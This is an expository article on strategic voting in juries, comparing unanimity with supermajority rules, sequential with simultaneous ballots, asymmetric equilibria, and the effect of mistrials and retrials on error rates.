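Feddersen and Pesendorfer propose a different way of protecting the innocent, writing that "it would be better to combine a supermajority rule with a larger jury" (quoted in Costinot and Kartik, 2009, *On Optimal Voting Rules with Homogeneous Preferences*). A supermajority rule here requires more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. The table below compares unanimity with a two-thirds rule for juries of different sizes, again with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9.

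| Jurors | False convictions, unanimity | False acquittals, unanimity | False convictions, two thirds | False acquittals, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53% | 61% | 1.70% | 9.9% |
| 12 | 0.69% | 65% | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| 24 | 0.77% | 68% | 0.04% | 1.4% |
| Limit | 0.84% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

With six jurors, an innocent defendant is less likely to be convicted under unanimity than under a two-thirds rule. Doubling the jury to twelve, and again to 24, makes juries more likely to convict the innocent and acquit the guilty under unanimity, and less likely to make either error under the two-thirds rule. A jury of 24 that needs sixteen votes convicts about 1 in 2,800 innocent defendants. The improvement under the two-thirds rule depends on the additional jurors bringing independent evidence.

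Costinot and Kartik show that if jurors share the same threshold, the best rule doesn't depend on whether they vote strategically. It requires as many guilty votes as the guilty signals that would be needed to justify conviction if all the signals were public, which is seven in the main example with twelve jurors. Informative voting is then an equilibrium, and every verdict is the one the jurors would choose if they could see all the evidence. No other rule achieves this, however the jurors behave. The result also holds for a mixture of strategic and naive jurors, for jurors of unequal accuracy and for correlated signals. With unequal jurors, though, the best rule may have to weight some votes more than others.

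A legislature would have trouble applying this rule because the right number of votes depends on how accurate jurors are. With a threshold of 0.9, the right number is seven if signals are right 80% of the time, eight if they are right 70% of the time and nine if they are right 60% of the time. The rule is also best only by the jurors' own standard. In the main example, requiring seven votes minimizes their expected loss, but requiring eight convicts fewer innocent defendants. A legislature that puts more weight on protecting the innocent than jurors do could reasonably choose eight, though unanimity is not best by either standard in this example.

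Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that the theory was not a recommendation to change the law, and that for several reasons the paper does not establish that courts should abandon unanimous verdicts. The model leaves out discussion among jurors and counts every split jury as an acquittal.

Courts could also keep unanimity and use fewer jurors. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, model wrongful convictions, wrongful acquittals and hung juries together, and find that either large non-unanimous juries or small unanimous ones can make verdicts more accurate. In the basic model, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, a unanimous jury of four convicts 0.36% of innocent defendants, about half the rate for a unanimous jury of twelve. But the jury of four also acquits 57% of the guilty, so it is far less accurate overall than a jury of twelve that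 needs eight votes.

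## Why the order of voting makes no difference in theory

The error rates above come from jurors who vote at the same time, without knowing whether the others are voting guilty. Dekel and Piccione prove that, under unanimity, strategic jurors who vote in sequence are just as likely to convict an innocent defendant. Jurors late in a roll call see most of the votes before casting their own, and they could block a conviction if the early jurors had voted guilty too readily. But what they learn from the earlier votes gives them no reason to vote differently than they would in a simultaneous vote.

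### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3 in the paper covers every equilibrium under the unanimity rule in which the jury has some chance of convicting. Any such equilibrium of simultaneous voting is also an equilibrium of a roll call, and of any mixture of the two, such as a ballot in which four jurors vote together and the other eight vote after seeing the results. The converse holds too, so changing the order neither adds nor removes equilibria of this kind.

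Once one juror votes not guilty, the defendant goes free whatever the remaining jurors do, so none of them can make a mistake. A juror's strategy can therefore affect the verdict only through how she votes when everyone before her has voted guilty. That part of her strategy consists of one probability of a guilty vote for each signal, as does a whole strategy for simultaneous voting, so a strategy for either procedure can be used in the other.

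A juror's best vote is also the same in both procedures. Take the fifth juror of twelve. In a simultaneous vote, her choice matters only if the other eleven vote guilty, so she works out the probability of guilt from her own signal and eleven guilty votes. In a roll call, her choice matters only if the four jurors before her voted guilty and the seven after her do too. She again combines her signal with eleven guilty votes, four that she has seen and seven that she supposes. Since the other eleven jurors follow the same strategies in both procedures, their guilty votes are equally good evidence in both, and she arrives at the same probability of guilt. The same reasoning applies to every juror and every signal. So if no juror can gain by departing from a set of strategies under one procedure, none can under the other.

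With the losses of the basic model, a juror's expected gain from voting guilty instead of not guilty is

Pr(all the others vote guilty) × (b − q),

where b is the probability of guilt given her signal and guilty votes from everyone else. Seeing earlier votes changes the first factor, often by a lot, but leaves b alone. Only the sign of the gain matters to her choice, and that depends on whether b is above or below her threshold. (If the jury could never convict, there would be jurors for whom the first factor was zero and b had no definite value, so the theorem sets such equilibria aside.)

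Under unanimity, an early juror can't use her vote to influence the later ones. A single not guilty vote acquits the defendant, so later jurors' votes matter only if every earlier vote was guilty. She can't warn them of her doubts without acquitting the defendant herself.

The proof does not require jurors to be alike. They may differ in accuracy or in their thresholds, and they may have unequal roles, with some always voting guilty so that the others decide the verdict. Dekel and Piccione conclude that the procedure for choosing a jury's voting order is "of no consequence", whatever happens before the vote.

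### Following a roll call

In the jury of three with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, jurors with innocent signals vote guilty with probability 0.176 in the symmetric equilibrium. Suppose the three vote one after another and keep to this strategy. Each guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by about 2.45, and a juror's own innocent signal divides them by four. The table covers a juror who has an innocent signal and has seen only guilty votes.

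| Juror | Guilty votes seen | Probability of guilt on what she knows | Chance that her vote decides the verdict | Probability of guilt if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 20% | 23% | 60% |
| Second | 1 | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Third | 2 | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The third juror has seen the other two vote guilty, so she doesn't have to suppose that they did. If her own signal points to innocence, the probability of guilt is exactly 60%, which is her threshold for convicting. She is therefore indifferent between the two votes and may as well vote guilty 17.6% of the time.

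The first juror's guilty vote leads to a conviction only if the other two jurors also vote guilty. She therefore supposes that they will, and reaches the same 60% as the third juror, who has seen two guilty votes. The second juror has seen one guilty vote and supposes the other, so she reaches 60% too.

Out of 500 innocent defendants, the first juror votes to convict about 170, the second votes to convict 58 of those, and the third votes to convict 20 of those 58. This is the same 4.0% false conviction rate as in a simultaneous ballot.

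With twelve jurors, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the last juror has many more votes to learn from, but both error rates are still the same as in a simultaneous ballot. Each guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by about 1.39. A juror with an innocent signal puts the probability of guilt at 20% if she votes first. She considers guilt more likely than not once she has seen five guilty votes, and she reaches 90% if she votes last and has seen eleven. At 90% she is again exactly at her threshold, and she votes guilty as often as every other juror with an innocent signal.

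The last juror doesn't save more innocent defendants because, by her own standard, she has no error to correct. When the other eleven have voted guilty and her own signal is innocent, nine in ten defendants are guilty. She would do better if she could see the other jurors' signals, because some of them voted guilty despite innocent signals and she can't tell which from a roll call.

### Rules that require fewer votes

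For rules short of unanimity, Dekel and Piccione prove a weaker result. Under any rule requiring at least half the votes, if strategies form a symmetric equilibrium of simultaneous voting in which votes depend on the evidence, the same strategies are an equilibrium in any order of voting (Theorem 1).

Suppose a jury of twelve needs eight votes to convict. A juror is then pivotal only if seven of the others vote guilty and four vote not guilty. If she votes ninth and has seen six guilty votes and two not guilty votes, her vote matters only if exactly one of the last three jurors votes guilty, which again makes seven guilty and four not guilty. She has learned only how particular jurors voted, which doesn't help her if the jurors are equally accurate and follow the same strategy.

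Knowing how each earlier juror voted can be valuable if jurors are not equally accurate. Suppose three jurors decide by majority rule, each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not, and their signals are right 90%, 60% and 70% of the time. When they vote simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for all three to follow their signals. If they instead vote in that order, and the first votes guilty and the second not guilty, the third knows that the most accurate juror received a guilty signal and the least accurate an innocent one. Even if her own signal is innocent, she puts the probability of guilt at 72% and votes guilty. In a simultaneous ballot, she could infer only that the other two disagreed if her vote mattered. Under unanimity, voting in sequence gives her no extra information for her decision, because her vote matters only if both of the others vote guilty, and she can assume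 that in a simultaneous ballot too.

Theorem 1 also doesn't rule out new equilibria under sequential voting, and some of them are better than anything simultaneous voting can achieve under the same rule. Dekel and Piccione give an example with three jurors and majority rule, in which conviction is justified only if all three signals point to guilt. (In the basic model with p = 0.8, this is so when q is 0.9.) The first juror votes against her signal, guilty if it is innocent and not guilty if it is guilty. If she votes guilty, the other two both vote not guilty, and the defendant is acquitted. If she votes not guilty, they follow their own signals, and a conviction needs both of their votes. The jury therefore convicts exactly when all three signals are guilty, which is the best possible result. Under a unanimity rule, a juror can't use this code because a single not guilty vote would settle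 the case.

### Roll calls and information cascades

A run of guilty votes in a roll call resembles an information cascade, but the usual theory of cascades is about people who each make their own decision. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe a line of people who choose in turn whether to adopt something new. Each has a private signal and wants only her own choice to be right. Ann goes first and follows her signal, which Bob can infer from her choice. If she adopted, Bob adopts too if his signal agrees and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, Carol adopts whatever her own signal is, because their choices outweigh it. Nobody can learn anything from her choice, so everyone after her is in the same position she was. If signals are right 80% of the time, about one line in seven ends up making the wrong choice, however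 long it grows.

The order changes what people do in this model, since Carol would have followed her own signal if everybody had chosen at once. People can also ignore whoever comes later, because nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's choice. Jurors, by contrast, share a single verdict and have to think about the votes still to come, so the first juror may vote guilty on an innocent signal, while Ann would never adopt on an unfavorable one. The evidence also keeps accumulating in the symmetric equilibrium. In the jury of three, the third guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by 2.45, the same as the first.

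Other equilibria can look much more like a cascade. In the same jury, it is an equilibrium for the first two jurors to follow their signals and for the third to vote guilty regardless of her own. These strategies are also an equilibrium in a secret ballot, where the third juror votes guilty without having seen the other votes. In a roll call, however, anyone watching would think she was giving in to the other two. Dekel and Piccione therefore warn that apparent cascades in voting can be deceptive.

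Under other rules, however, strategic voters can produce a real cascade. Ali and Kartik (2012) show in *Herding with collective preferences* that a roll call has an equilibrium in which each person votes as if she alone were deciding, given her own signal and the votes she has seen. With even prior odds and a threshold of one half, once one side leads by two votes, every later voter follows it. If signals are right 80% of the time, the leading side is wrong in about 1 case in 17. Under majority rule this error persists however many people vote, whereas a large group would almost never be wrong if everyone voted at the same time according to their own signals.

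Dekel and Piccione see no reason to think that voters are more likely to reach a bad equilibrium when they vote in sequence. Ali and Kartik reasonably reply that their equilibrium doesn't require anyone to reason about being pivotal, so naive voters could reach it too. The disagreement matters less for unanimous juries, because if the jury of three votes the way Ali and Kartik describe, the third juror always votes guilty, and that equilibrium also exists under simultaneous voting. Real jurors may still imitate one another more than the theory predicts, and Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) suggest this may be why their six-person laboratory juries convicted more often when voting in sequence.

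### When the order could matter

The theorem assumes that the order of voting doesn't depend on the jurors' evidence. In *Voting with Endogenous Timing*, Schmieter (2022) drops this assumption and lets each juror decide, after seeing her own evidence, whether to vote in a first round or wait for a second and see the early votes. In an example with two jurors, a unanimity rule and evidence that varies in strength, jurors with strong evidence either way vote in the first round, and those with weaker evidence wait. The verdict is right about 83% of the time, compared with 80% if both have to vote at the same time.

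The gain can be far greater in a larger jury. Schmieter proves that as the number of jurors grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches certainty, even under unanimity and even if each juror receives only a guilty or an innocent signal. In the main example with twelve jurors, every juror with a guilty signal votes guilty in the first round and every juror with an innocent signal waits. Those who wait can count the guilty signals. If there are at least seven, they all vote guilty, and otherwise they all vote not guilty. This unanimous jury makes no more errors of either kind than a jury that votes informatively under a seven-vote rule. No juror has a reason to depart from the plan, because every verdict is the one the jurors would choose if they could see all the evidence. But the plan depends on every juror understanding that waiting indicates an innocent signal. In a fixed roll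 call, a juror can't indicate this by waiting, because she has to vote when her turn comes.

Talking would serve the same purpose as waiting. Dekel and Piccione leave out discussion during the vote and straw votes, which are nonbinding trial ballots. Their theorem still holds if jurors talk beforehand, because that affects only what they know when the voting starts. But a juror who could speak between votes could reveal an innocent signal without having to vote to acquit.

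The theorem also allows for only two outcomes. If a split vote leads to a hung jury instead of an acquittal, a single not guilty vote no longer settles the verdict, and the first step of the proof fails. With three or more outcomes, a vote can be pivotal in more than one way, and earlier votes show which of these ways is still possible. Dekel and Piccione (2014), in *The Strategic Dis/advantage of Voting Early*, find that timing can matter in elections with three candidates. Late voters can avoid wasting their votes on a candidate who can no longer win, and early voters can help eliminate a candidate. As Schmieter notes, Marco Battaglini showed in 2005 that if people are free to abstain, which jurors are not, even a tiny burden of voting can break the equivalence between simultaneous and sequential voting.

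### The jury that always acquits

Theorem 3 leaves out equilibria in which the jury can never convict, such as the one in which everybody always votes not guilty. A roll call can make a difference in these cases. Suppose three jurors all know that the defendant is guilty and want to convict. In a simultaneous ballot they might still all vote not guilty, since a single guilty vote would not change the verdict. In a roll call, if the first two vote guilty, the third decides the verdict, so she votes guilty. The second juror foresees this, so she votes guilty if the first has. The first foresees both votes, so she votes guilty as well, and the jury convicts.

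Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if every player would choose well at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Dekel and Piccione credit Sloth, in *The Theory of Voting and Equilibria in Noncooperative Games* (1993), with noticing that voting in sequence rules out implausible equilibria in this way. In an earlier paper, *Non-Cooperative Models of Voting* (1990), Sloth shows that when voters choose between two alternatives, the subgame perfect outcomes of an open roll call are the same as the "sophisticated" outcomes of a secret ballot, which are those that remain after voters have repeatedly ruled out strategies that could never serve them better than another.

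Unlike Sloth's voters, jurors have private information. In the jury of three with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, suppose that everyone expects not guilty votes, but the first two jurors vote guilty. If the third juror treats these votes as accidents unrelated to the evidence and has a guilty signal herself, she puts the probability of guilt at 80%. She votes guilty, and the equilibrium in which everyone acquits unravels from the last juror back to the first. But she might instead take each unexpected guilty vote as a sign that the juror had an innocent signal. She would then put the probability at only 20% and vote not guilty, and the equilibrium would survive. The definition of equilibrium allows this perverse reading of a guilty vote, so Dekel and Piccione say only that the equilibrium need not survive a roll call.

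## When a few jurors decide and the rest follow

A unanimous jury of twelve has many equilibria, or ways of voting that no juror would want to change alone, even excluding the one in which everyone acquits. The error rates given earlier for strategic juries of twelve come from the symmetric equilibrium. In other equilibria the jurors take on different roles, and the risk to an innocent defendant depends on which equilibrium they play. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the false conviction rate ranges from 0.36% to 1.2% across the equilibria in which the jury can convict. The table shows four of them, with the loss per 1,000 trials on the same scale as before.

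| How the twelve jurors vote | False conviction rate | False acquittal rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight always vote guilty; four vote guilty on 6% of innocent signals | 0.36% | 56.6% | 30.0 |
| All twelve vote guilty on 58% of innocent signals | 0.69% | 65.5% | 35.9 |
| Nine always vote guilty; three follow their signals | 0.80% | 48.8% | 28.0 |
| Two follow their signals; ten vote guilty on 86% of innocent signals | 1.22% | 51.8% | 31.4 |

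A juror who always votes guilty tells the others nothing about the evidence. If eight jurors do this, the other four are in the same position as a jury of four, and they vote as such a jury would.

### The best equilibrium for the jurors

The third row, in which three jurors follow their signals, has the lowest loss. This is an instance of Theorem 4 in Dekel and Piccione, which finds the best set of monotonic strategies for jurors who share a threshold and receive one of two signals. A strategy is monotonic if the juror is at least as likely to vote guilty on a guilty signal as on an innocent one. Under unanimity, if informative voting by the whole jury fails because jurors with innocent signals would vote guilty, the best plan is for some jurors to follow their signals and the rest to vote guilty regardless of their signals.

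We can find how many jurors should follow their signals by supposing that they announce them one at a time and that the first innocent signal settles the verdict. If g guilty signals came before it, the odds of guilt are 4^(g − 1) to 1, and the jurors convict if the odds are above 9 to 1. Two guilty signals give odds of only 4 to 1, while three give 16 to 1. An innocent signal should therefore lead to an acquittal if it is among the first three and make no difference after that, so three jurors should follow their signals. If a fourth did too, she would sometimes block a conviction when the odds of guilt were 16 to 1, and if only two did, the jury would sometimes convict when the odds were 4 to 1.

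The false conviction rate is then 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the false acquittal rate is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. In 1,000 trials where half the defendants are guilty, the jury convicts four innocent people and acquits 244 guilty ones, for a loss of 4 × 0.9 + 244 × 0.1 = 28.0. In the symmetric equilibrium, it convicts about 3.5 innocent people and acquits 327 guilty ones, for a loss of 35.9. The jurors prefer the equilibrium with three deciders because it convicts many more of the guilty, although an innocent defendant is slightly more likely to be convicted.

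### Twelve people deciding as three

The nine followers hold three quarters of the jury's evidence, but none of it affects the verdict. When the three deciders convict an innocent defendant, about seven of the nine followers have innocent signals on average. If all nine do, the combined evidence makes innocence about 4,000 times as likely as guilt, and the jury still convicts. Adding jurors doesn't help, because the number of deciders depends on p and q, not on the size of the jury, so three jurors would also decide the verdict in a jury of 100. If jurors were more cautious, there would be more deciders, with five at a threshold of 0.99.

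Rules that require fewer votes waste less of the evidence. The next table applies Theorem 4 to each rule for a jury of twelve.

| Guilty votes needed | Jurors who follow their signals | Jurors who always vote guilty | False conviction rate | False acquittal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 0 | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 11 | 1 | 0.20% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.31% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.47% | 14.8% |
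| 11 | 5 | 7 | 0.67% | 26.3% |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 0.80% | 48.8% |

Each required vote beyond eight turns two more jurors into followers and makes an innocent defendant more likely to be convicted. Unanimity can therefore convict more innocent people than a weaker rule even outside the symmetric equilibrium, though the comparison depends somewhat on which equilibrium the jurors play. In the equilibrium with a false conviction rate of 0.36%, a unanimous jury is slightly less likely to convict an innocent defendant than a seven-vote jury that votes informatively, but more likely to do so than an eight-vote jury in its best equilibrium.

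Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry*, describe the fixed votes as an effort to "de-bias" the voting rule. If nine jurors always vote guilty, a rule requiring twelve guilty votes out of twelve becomes one requiring three out of three from the remaining jurors. Heese and Lauermann note that whenever a rule requires more than a majority in the standard model, the best asymmetric equilibrium is strictly better for the voters than the best symmetric one.

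A few people can also decide for everyone under majority rule. In an example from the same paper, three voters follow their signals, while half of the rest always vote one way and half the other. If signals are right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 10% of cases, however many people vote. But these voters have a much better equilibrium, in which everybody follows their own signal. Heese and Lauermann also prove that such failures can't persist in large elections decided by majority rule if each voter has even a small chance of being a partisan, who favors one side whatever the evidence. A unanimous jury has no better equilibrium, because letting three jurors decide is already the best it can do.

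### Agreeing on who decides

Economists usually study the symmetric equilibrium, but Dekel and Piccione question that habit. They prove in Theorem 5 that, exact ties aside, the plan with a few deciders is the only strict equilibrium of simultaneous voting in which the verdict depends on the evidence. In a strict equilibrium, each juror would do worse by changing her vote. When a decider's vote is pivotal, an innocent signal leaves the odds of guilt at 4 to 1, below the 9 to 1 she requires to convict. A follower with an innocent signal faces odds of 16 to 1. Both odds are far enough from 9 to 1 that small mistakes by the others wouldn't change either vote. In the symmetric equilibrium, a juror with an innocent signal is indifferent between the two votes, so she has no reason to vote guilty 58% of the time instead of, say, 40%.

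The strict equilibrium is difficult to reach because every juror has to know who the three deciders are, and there are 220 ways to choose them. Suppose the jurors understand that three should decide but can't agree on which three, so each follows her signal with probability one quarter and otherwise votes guilty. On average three jurors still follow their signals, but the false conviction rate rises from 0.8% to 6.9%. In about 3% of trials no juror follows her signal, and the jury convicts automatically. A failed attempt at this equilibrium is far more likely to convict an innocent defendant than either the equilibrium itself or the symmetric one.

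There is a little evidence that groups can coordinate on different roles. Heese and Lauermann cite a 1996 voting experiment by Ladha, Miller and Oppenheimer whose participants used asymmetric strategies and earned more than any symmetric equilibrium would have allowed. Jurors could also agree on roles by talking, but then they could simply share their signals, which would be much better than ignoring nine of them.

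### Followers who aren't swayed

In a roll call, the obvious arrangement is for the first three jurors to decide and the other nine to follow. This would look like a cascade, as in the jury of three described earlier, but the followers would cast the same votes in a secret ballot.

If the three deciders vote last instead, nine jurors vote guilty before anyone has used any evidence, and then those three vote independently. The sequence looks different, but both error rates stay the same. An observer can't tell from the sequence of votes alone whether jurors are giving in to the majority. She would need to know how the same jurors would have voted without seeing the earlier votes.

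Dekel and Piccione's Theorem 2 extends this equivalence to voting rules that don't require unanimity. It covers plans in which one group of jurors all use the same signal-dependent strategy and the rest always vote the same way, whatever their signals. Such a plan is an equilibrium of simultaneous voting exactly when it is an equilibrium in every order of voting.

If the followers vote last, they still have reason to follow the plan after an unexpected vote, provided that more signs of guilt never make conviction less attractive. Under the eleven-vote rule in the table, five jurors follow their signals, and four guilty votes among them are enough to convict. Suppose one of the seven followers votes not guilty by mistake. A later follower's vote now matters only if all five of those jurors voted guilty. Five guilty votes are stronger evidence than the four required before, so she is even more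 willing to vote guilty.

### When seeing earlier votes does help

Theorem 4 applies to every order of voting, so a roll call can do better than a simultaneous vote only if the jurors use a strategy that isn't monotonic or receive more than two signals. Dekel and Piccione give an example of each, both with three jurors, two of whom must vote to convict for a conviction.

The first is the code described earlier, in which the opening juror votes against her own signal to tell the other two whether to acquit. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the best these jurors can do in a simultaneous vote is for one always to vote not guilty while the other two follow their signals, which gives a loss of 36 per 1,000 trials. The code reduces the loss to 28 by making the jury convict only when all three signals are guilty. Three jurors under a unanimity rule get the same result by each following her own signal.

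The example with three signals doesn't depend on inverted votes. Conviction may be right, slightly wrong or disastrous, with equal prior probability, and each juror's signal is high, middle or low. If conviction is right, a juror's signal is high or middle with equal probability. If it is slightly wrong, all three signals are equally likely. If it is disastrous, the signal is middle or low with equal probability. A single low signal therefore proves the jury shouldn't convict.

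In the best simultaneous vote, one juror votes guilty unless her signal is low, and the other two vote guilty only if their signals are high. The jury makes an avoidable mistake by convicting when the first juror has a low signal and the other two have high ones, since their two votes are enough to convict. If the first juror votes before the others, they learn from her not guilty vote that her signal is low, and both vote to acquit. This raises the expected value of the vote by only about 1% when a right conviction is worth 1, a slightly wrong one −0.2 and an acquittal zero.

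Both gains come from later jurors responding to a not guilty vote. Under unanimity that vote would already have settled the case, so by Theorem 3 the loss of 28 for the jury of twelve is the lowest any equilibrium can achieve in any fixed order of voting.

### Who should vote first

When strategic jurors differ in ability and vote under a unanimity rule, it doesn't matter whether the best ones vote early or late. Suppose three of the twelve jurors have signals that are right 80% of the time, and the other nine have signals that are right 70% of the time. It is an equilibrium for the three abler jurors to decide the verdict, wherever they come in the voting order.

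Under other rules the order can matter. Dekel and Piccione remark that the better informed should vote earlier if jurors share a common goal, there are two signals, and the jurors can be ranked by how informative their signals are. They add that it is easy to construct examples in which the best-informed voter should not go first, and they doubt that any general principle exists.

Alpern and Chen (2017) found such cases in *The importance of voting order for jury decisions by sequential majority voting*, where jurors receive signals of varying strength and decide by majority. According to their later paper, *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, a search through the possible cases with three strategic jurors showed that the juror of middle ability should vote first and that the order of the other two made no difference.

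The later paper does establish a general principle, but for a different kind of juror, the "honest" juror, who wants her own vote to be right and doesn't consider whether it is pivotal. Under majority rule with three such jurors, the verdict is most reliable if the juror of middle ability votes first, the ablest second and the least able last. If the ablest goes first, the others may copy her and their evidence is lost, and if she goes last, the other two may have already settled the verdict. When the three are close in ability, a secret ballot is more reliable than voting in any order, because honest jurors who can't see earlier votes can't copy them.

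*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) studies experts who want to appear well informed. They speak in turn and a separate decision maker then chooses, so neither unanimity nor majority rule applies. An expert whose evidence conflicts with what the others have said will hide it if it is too weak to outweigh theirs, because she would probably turn out to be wrong. If the best-informed expert speaks first, nobody after her will disagree. This will sometimes lead the decision maker to choose wrongly, unless the first expert's evidence outweighs everyone else's combined.

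The old practice of hearing junior members first, which this seems to favor, can also fail. In one of their examples, four experts are right about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Suppose the first three have evidence of guilt and the best has evidence of innocence. Taken together, the evidence favors guilt. If they speak from least to most able, the first two say guilty, and the third would then say guilty whatever her evidence, so her statement reveals nothing about it. The fourth says innocent, and because her opinion outweighs those of the first two, the group decides wrongly. If the last two swap places, everyone's evidence counts and the decision is right.

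Only one of these results shows that order matters under unanimity, and it is also about honest jurors. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* proves that when two honest jurors must agree, the verdict is more often right if the abler one votes first. In the paper's example, a patient who will have an operation only if two doctors recommend it should see the better doctor first. Theorem 3 doesn't apply because these jurors ignore the votes still to come.

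A voting order that makes verdicts more accurate overall can also convict more innocent defendants. Suppose two honest jurors each receive a signal of guilt or innocence, which is right 90% of the time for one juror and 60% for the other. Each votes to convict if guilt seems more likely than not. If the more accurate juror votes first, the other always follows a guilty vote, and the verdict is right 90% of the time. If the less accurate juror votes first, both follow their own signals, and the verdict is right only 75% of the time. But the jury convicts 10% of innocent defendants in the first case and only 4% in the second.

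## Hung juries and retrials

Federal courts and 49 states require a unanimous vote to acquit as well as to convict, according to *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (Povilonis 2026). If even one of the twelve jurors disagrees with the rest, the jury hangs, the judge declares a mistrial, and prosecutors may try the defendant again before new jurors. The basic model differs in that a split jury acquits the defendant.

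When a split vote leads to a mistrial, a juror can be pivotal in two ways. If the other eleven vote guilty, she chooses between a conviction and a mistrial. If the other eleven vote not guilty, she chooses between a mistrial and an acquittal. The first case is strong evidence of guilt and the second is strong evidence of innocence, so a strategic juror can no longer assume that the others' evidence points to guilt.

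### Coughlan's mistrial model

Coughlan added mistrials to the jury model in his defense of unanimity. Takagi (2012), in *Political Economy of Committee Voting and Its Application*, describes a version of Coughlan's model in which a new jury replaces each hung one until a jury reaches a verdict. Each new jury starts from the same prior probability of guilt. Wrong verdicts carry the same losses as in the basic model, and a mistrial itself carries no loss.

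If everyone on the earlier jury of three (p = 0.8, q = 0.6) votes informatively in a simultaneous ballot, the jury reaches the right verdict in 51.2% of trials, reaches the wrong one in 0.8%, and hangs in the other 48%. If retrials continue until there is a verdict, about 1.5% of guilty defendants and the same share of innocent ones get the wrong verdict (0.8/52).

Would a juror with an innocent signal follow it? In 1,000 trials, she receives an innocent signal 500 times, and her vote matters in 340 of those 500 trials.

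| Other two votes | Trials | Loss if she votes guilty | Loss if she votes not guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guilty | 80 | 9.6 (conviction) | 0.5 (retrial) |
| Both not guilty | 260 | 2.4 (retrial) | 1.6 (acquittal) |
| Total | 340 | 12.0 | 2.1 |

In the basic model, the juror votes guilty because blocking a conviction means an acquittal. When a hung jury leads to a retrial instead, she votes not guilty, because the 64 guilty defendants among the 80 go before another jury, which will probably convict them.

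The calculation has the same form for any jury size. Let e be the share of defendants who eventually receive the wrong verdict. For a guilty defendant, let A be the chance that all the other jurors vote guilty and B the chance that they all vote not guilty. For an innocent defendant, the two chances swap. With even prior odds, the gain from voting guilty on an innocent signal is proportional to

[(1 − p)(1 − q) − pq] × [Ae + B(1 − e)].

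The second bracket is always positive, so the first decides her vote. It is negative when q is above 1 − p. In the same way, a juror with a guilty signal votes guilty if q is below p. Informative voting is therefore an equilibrium exactly when a juror deciding alone would follow her signal:

1 − p ≤ q ≤ p.

If the prior probability of guilt is π, the condition becomes

[π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − p)/p] ≤ q/(1 − q) ≤ [π/(1 − π)] × [p/(1 − p)].

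Jurors may have different thresholds, as long as each one is within this range.

The condition stays the same if a verdict requires fewer votes, as long as conviction and acquittal require the same number. Jurors therefore vote informatively under all of these rules, and the strictest produces the fewest errors, as Coughlan concludes. The next table shows this for twelve jurors with p = 0.8 and q = 0.7.

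| Votes needed for either verdict | Wrong verdicts | Juries that hang | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 250 | 1.6% | 1.02 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,600 | 7.2% | 1.08 |
| 9 | 1 in 13,000 | 20.5% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1 in 123,000 | 44.2% | 1.8 |
| 11 | 1 in 1.4 million | 72.5% | 3.6 |
| 12 | 1 in 17 million | 93.1% | 14.6 |

The earlier main example, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, fails Coughlan's condition when prior odds are even, because a single guilty signal makes guilt only 80% likely and a juror requires 90% to convict. But this makes little difference. In one symmetric equilibrium, jurors with innocent signals always vote not guilty and jurors with guilty signals vote guilty about 98.5% of the time. The false conviction rate is then about 1 in 21 million, compared with 0.69% when a split jury meant an acquittal. The reversal that Feddersen and Pesendorfer found therefore depends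 heavily on what happens after a split vote.

### When retrials are costly

In 1998, Feddersen and Pesendorfer responded to an early version of Coughlan's paper by objecting that his result depends on retrials being cheap. Their objection is clearly right when applied to the claim that unanimity is the best rule. In the table, requiring twelve votes instead of eleven adds about 16 million retrials for each wrong verdict it prevents. No court system would accept that, and a rule requiring eight or nine votes would look better at almost any realistic cost per retrial.

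Innocent defendants bear much of this burden. With twelve informative jurors and p = 0.8, the first jury has a 7% chance of acquitting an innocent defendant and a 93% chance of hanging. After ten trials, about half of all innocent defendants would still have no verdict. Each new trial also gives another jury a chance to convict. An innocent defendant's risk of conviction would be 1 in 244 million if a split vote freed him, but it is almost fifteen times as high if he is retried until a jury reaches a verdict.

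The larger danger for an innocent defendant is that he pleads guilty to end the case. Suppose the chance of this is 1% after each mistrial. If jurors vote as before, about 12% of innocent defendants eventually plead guilty. The model's figure of 1 in 17 million is then almost useless as a measure of an innocent defendant's real risk.

With even prior odds, however, costly retrials give jurors another reason to vote informatively. In the jury of three, a juror with an innocent signal is more likely to face two not guilty votes (260 trials) than two guilty votes (80 trials). If she wants to avoid a mistrial, she should vote not guilty, as her signal suggests.

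The objection is much stronger if most defendants are guilty and jurors know it. When the prior probability of guilt is above p, a juror with an innocent signal still thinks guilt is more likely than not. She therefore expects the others to vote unanimously guilty more often than unanimously not guilty, and should vote guilty to avoid a mistrial. For twelve jurors with p = 0.8, q = 0.9 and 90% of defendants guilty, informative voting is an equilibrium if jurors lose nothing from a retrial. It fails if their loss from a retrial is more than about a hundred-millionth of their loss from a false conviction. This threshold is so small because retrials almost never end in the wrong verdict when jurors lose nothing from them, so she gives up almost no accuracy by choosing the vote less likely to cause a retrial.

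### Jurors who know about earlier mistrials

In Coughlan's model, later jurors learn nothing from earlier hung juries. Kojima and Takagi (2010), in *A theory of hung juries and informative voting*, point out that jurors may know about previous mistrials from newspapers. They prove that when jurors know this, informative voting can be an equilibrium only if signals are equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants.

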